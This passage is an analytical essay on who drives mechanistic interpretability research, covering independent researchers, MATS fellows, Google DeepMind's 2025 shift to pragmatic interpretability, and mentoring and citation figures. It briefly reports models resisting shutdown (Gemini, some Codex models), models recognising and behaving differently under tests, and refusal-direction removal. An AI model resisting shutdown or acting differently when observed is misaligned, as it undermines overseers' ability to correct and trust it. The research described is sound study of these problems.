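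The last column is a better guide to influence than the dates. Reuse is the strongest evidence there, because a citation may be only a courtesy, and a new employee may bring skills to a laboratory without bringing a particular idea.

### Outsiders as followers

Olah's group put the terms "feature" and "circuit" into general use from 2020, and Anthropic's toy models made superposition a standard topic in 2022. Nanda continued much of this agenda after he left Anthropic, and in the winter of 2022–23 he posted *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* along with a guide for beginners. The problems cover toy language models, circuits in larger models, algorithmic problems, polysemanticity and superposition, training dynamics, tools and automation, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn.

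Several of these areas start from Anthropic's results. Nanda urged newcomers to explain anything they could about a one-layer transformer, because Anthropic had found induction heads in a two-layer model and then in much larger ones. He also asked whether fine-tuning strengthens a model's existing circuits or builds new ones. In 2025, fellows were asking a similar question about emergent misalignment.

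The resemblance doesn't show that the fellows were working through Nanda's list, because its nine areas cover most of what the field has done since, and a project that fits one of them could have come from elsewhere. A paper that credits a particular problem on the list would be better evidence. Nanda also seems to have been independent when he wrote the list, though the questions he passed on came from a laboratory.

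Independent researchers largely followed the laboratories from 2021 to 2023. That pattern doesn't explain the earlier logit lens. nostalgebraist published it five months after the first Circuits article, but that article was about image classifiers, and the logit lens needs neither features nor circuits. Saying that outsiders followed the laboratories also credits the laboratories with older academic work, since NLP researchers had been probing language models since 2016.

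### Outsiders as leaders

Steering vectors are the best example of outsiders leading. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind discussed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Anthropic had tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The best method was a vector made from a single contrasting pair of prompts, a technique Alexander Turner's group had posted in May 2023. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, though the field had put much more effort into them, and the DeepMind team couldn't think of another method they expected to do better.

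The credit is still shared with the academics who had steered models earlier and with the Anthropic co-author of the 2023 paper.

Laboratory staff also use outside results as reference points. The DeepMind team cited the refusal direction as a claim about a model's internals that makes a testable prediction, and the linear board in Othello-GPT as an unexpected discovery. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared OpenAI's newer method with Redwood Research's 2022 circuit, which has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is loose, because OpenAI trains new, sparser models for the purpose and Redwood explained an existing one.

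Outsiders have probably led most clearly in criticism. The DeepMind team named people who had argued for a more practical approach before it did, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Stephen Casper of MIT and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. In the comments, a co-author of the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* wrote that he had left interpretability out of it because he was sceptical, and called the disappointing outcome foreseeable. These critics worked at non-profits and universities, however, so their work is weak evidence of what volunteers and fellows achieved. The team also thanked colleagues at DeepMind and Anthropic who had made the same points.

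### Mentoring and hiring

Nanda's programme shows how closely independent research and the laboratories are connected. In August 2025, he reported that he had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also reported that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier laboratories, including Arthur Conmy, who led a team under him at Google DeepMind, and that two more led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

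Seven out of 50 is a modest hiring rate of 14%, but the number of people Nanda trained matters more. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people, so the 50 who had been through his programme equalled about a quarter of the field, though some of them may have left it. By the summer of 2026, according to MATS, he had worked with about 60 scholars.

Joseph Bloom wrote SAELens and maintained TransformerLens. Within a few years of being a scholar himself, he had mentored the feature absorption paper at LASR Labs and, MATS reports, become head of the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a post he still holds.

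The wider figures are also self-reported, and they measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, October 2026 | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security | How many are at frontier laboratories, or work on interpretability |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | About 80% work in AI safety and security | Whether the later, lower figure uses the same definition |
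| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time | How many of them would have joined without the fellowship |

An older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, better shows how the network forms. Through MATS, 63% of scholars had met a research collaborator, and 29% of alumni described their current work as independent alignment research. In a later analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 24 respondents credited the programme with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Only gains in skill (32) and a stronger CV (30) were more common. According to the analysis, alumni who stay involved are much more likely to answer.

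The two sides also set the field's research agenda together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MATS and several universities. Its lead authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, were both at Apollo. Sharkey had co-written the 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders, and Chughtai had led the 2023 work on group multiplication as a MATS fellow. Two years earlier, one former Anthropic employee had written the best-known list of open problems.

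Google DeepMind's strategy paper uses MATS projects as worked examples. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang looked for ways to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model an unwanted cue that appears in all its training data. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what reasoning models learn that their base models lack. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found latents that track whether a model knows facts about a name. Nanda's team supervised these three projects, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised a fourth, Christina Lu's study of the assistant persona.

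Some people have worked outside the network, such as Nostalgebraist, who named no employer, programme or mentor in 2020, and Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, who worked independently on emergent misalignment in 2026. But most of the outside results in the table after 2022 came from people with a mentor or co-author who worked at a laboratory, or soon would. Laboratory staff often choose the questions in these partnerships, and the fellows do most of the experiments. "Independent" therefore describes a researcher's employment more accurately than the source of the ideas.

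### What outsiders lack and what they have

Outsiders' biggest disadvantage is their lack of access to the most capable models. The DeepMind team was able to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour and signs that the model recognised tests. It attributed part of the success of Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to study the internals of each new model, when there is still a lot to find. Outsiders usually have to wait for an open model that behaves similarly, or train one to.

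Even a laboratory has only outside access to its competitors' models. Nanda's team at DeepMind had found that Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown because it was confused about its instructions, and that a clearer prompt solved the problem. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted. Nanda's team couldn't investigate because those models are closed.

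Funding from a laboratory doesn't necessarily bring access to its internal models, since Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. Computing budgets have grown quickly. MATS offered each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026, and offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks for winter 2027. That is ample for steering or probing open models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

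Outsiders can choose problems that no company needs to solve, and they can criticise a popular method without having to defend an employer's investment in it. Small models need little compute, and explanations of them are easier to check. Fellows and independent researchers found feature absorption, showed how much circuit scores depend on the test used, and compared autoencoder probes with strong baselines.

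Employees may have similar freedom, but they have a harder time proving it. The DeepMind team anticipated the question of whether it had changed direction to show its usefulness to Google, and said it had a lot of autonomy and simply thought the new approach was best. That may well be true, and its argument closely matches what outside critics had been saying for years.

Simple methods also reduce the advantage of more computing power. Nanda told Wiblin that the shutdown study required only carefully changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. Anyone could have done similar research on a good open model.

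### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The December 2025 paper is a useful test of how much a laboratory's decisions influence other researchers. Google DeepMind announced in it that its interpretability team had, over the previous year, given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, an experiment on today's models with a measurable result that tracks progress on that problem. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

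Researchers on the team first try the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, steering and probing, and design new ones only if those fail. They can still explore without a task, but for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. After that they look for a concrete prediction that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

The team gave two main reasons for the change. Newer models show behaviour worth studying, including deception and awareness of being tested, and progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. The team also regretted spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations, although nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered in practice. It learned much more once it tested them on tasks.

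The team does not count toy models, GPT-2 small or models built to show a particular behaviour among its "robustly useful" settings, and it expects stronger justification for projects that use them. Much of the independent research from 2022 to 2024 used models like these, which outsiders can afford. The team's preference for simple methods, though, suits people with small budgets.

The replies did not divide neatly into laboratories and outsiders. Gao, speaking for himself and not OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding. He compared the practical approach to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will work on a very different future system. In his view, progress is measurable because every existing method still scores zero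 on the strictest tests of an explanation.

A commenter answered that nobody can fully understand a system as detailed as a large model. Being sure of any one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Even approximate answers are difficult because some components take over when a researcher removes others, as the backup heads did in the Redwood circuit. This is a strong objection to certainty, but it mostly doesn't affect Gao's point about future systems.

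David Bau, whose group at Northeastern University develops nnsight, replied from the academic side with *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compared the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. Craftsmen there made useful spectacles, but Galileo ground his own lenses and pointed them at the sky for no practical reason. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is. One reader objected that Galileo was pursuing a major scientific question and wasn't idly curious. Bau agreed and edited the passage. He and the DeepMind team still disagree, mainly about whether a project needs a practical goal.

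Others rejected the choice between practical and ambitious interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argued that each camp gets something right and misses something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* pointed out that interpretability methods have to compete with simple methods that don't carry the same overhead. The projects that survive are therefore those that won the comparison, whether or not they explained anything. The DeepMind team partly accepts this risk, since it expects researchers to compare new methods with simple ones and says its members disagree about how much basic science to do.

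The strategy paper did not cause fellowship projects to change direction. Nanda's views had changed by July 2025, and in his call for applicants that August he named the high-level study of model behaviour and practical uses of interpretability as the areas that excited him. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) appeared on 24 November, about a week before the strategy paper. It set a deadline of 23 December and a five-week trial phase for about 32 people, starting on 2 February 2026.

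According to MATS's summer 2026 descriptions, the two streams led by DeepMind staff took the same approach. Nanda's used whatever tool suited the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning, and Conmy's tested interpretability techniques against baselines on safety problems. The Alignment Research Center still offered projects that aimed to explain mechanistically how networks behave, and another stream applied singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to interpretability.

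These descriptions record what mentors intended, and the finished papers may differ. They still suggest that fellows' topics depend mainly on their mentors. Nanda's stream changed when his views did, months before the announcement, while streams with other mentors kept the older aim.

### Citations, selection and what would have happened anyway

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of influence because they rise for other reasons too. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. By October 2026, it reported more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations, increases of about 43% and 130%. Old papers keep collecting citations, especially in a growing field, so the total would have risen even if the new papers had been unimportant. The figures also cover all of MATS's subjects, and fellows and their mentors naturally cite one another.

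Selection affects the hiring figures in a similar way. Applicants to Nanda's 2025 programme spent about 12 hours on a research problem. About 32 then entered the trial phase, and about eight went on to the main programme. People who pass that selection would often do well without the programme. But Nanda reported that five of the eight scholars in an earlier 2025 cohort had started with little experience of interpretability, so the programme probably taught them a good deal. Anthropic's figure is even harder to interpret, because the company both chooses the fellows and decides which of them to hire.

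Near-simultaneous discoveries give a rough idea of how much later the same findings would have come without volunteers. Noa Nabeshima and Bart Bussmann's team published Matryoshka autoencoders about a week apart, so losing either of them would have delayed the idea very little. A Harvard group published a similar steering method within about a month of Turner's post, and Anthropic was already working on sparse autoencoders.

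The refusal direction work probably made a larger difference. Andy Zou's group had most of what the result required six months before Andy Arditi's group announced it, but had not pursued removing directions. Without the fellows, the result might have come considerably later.
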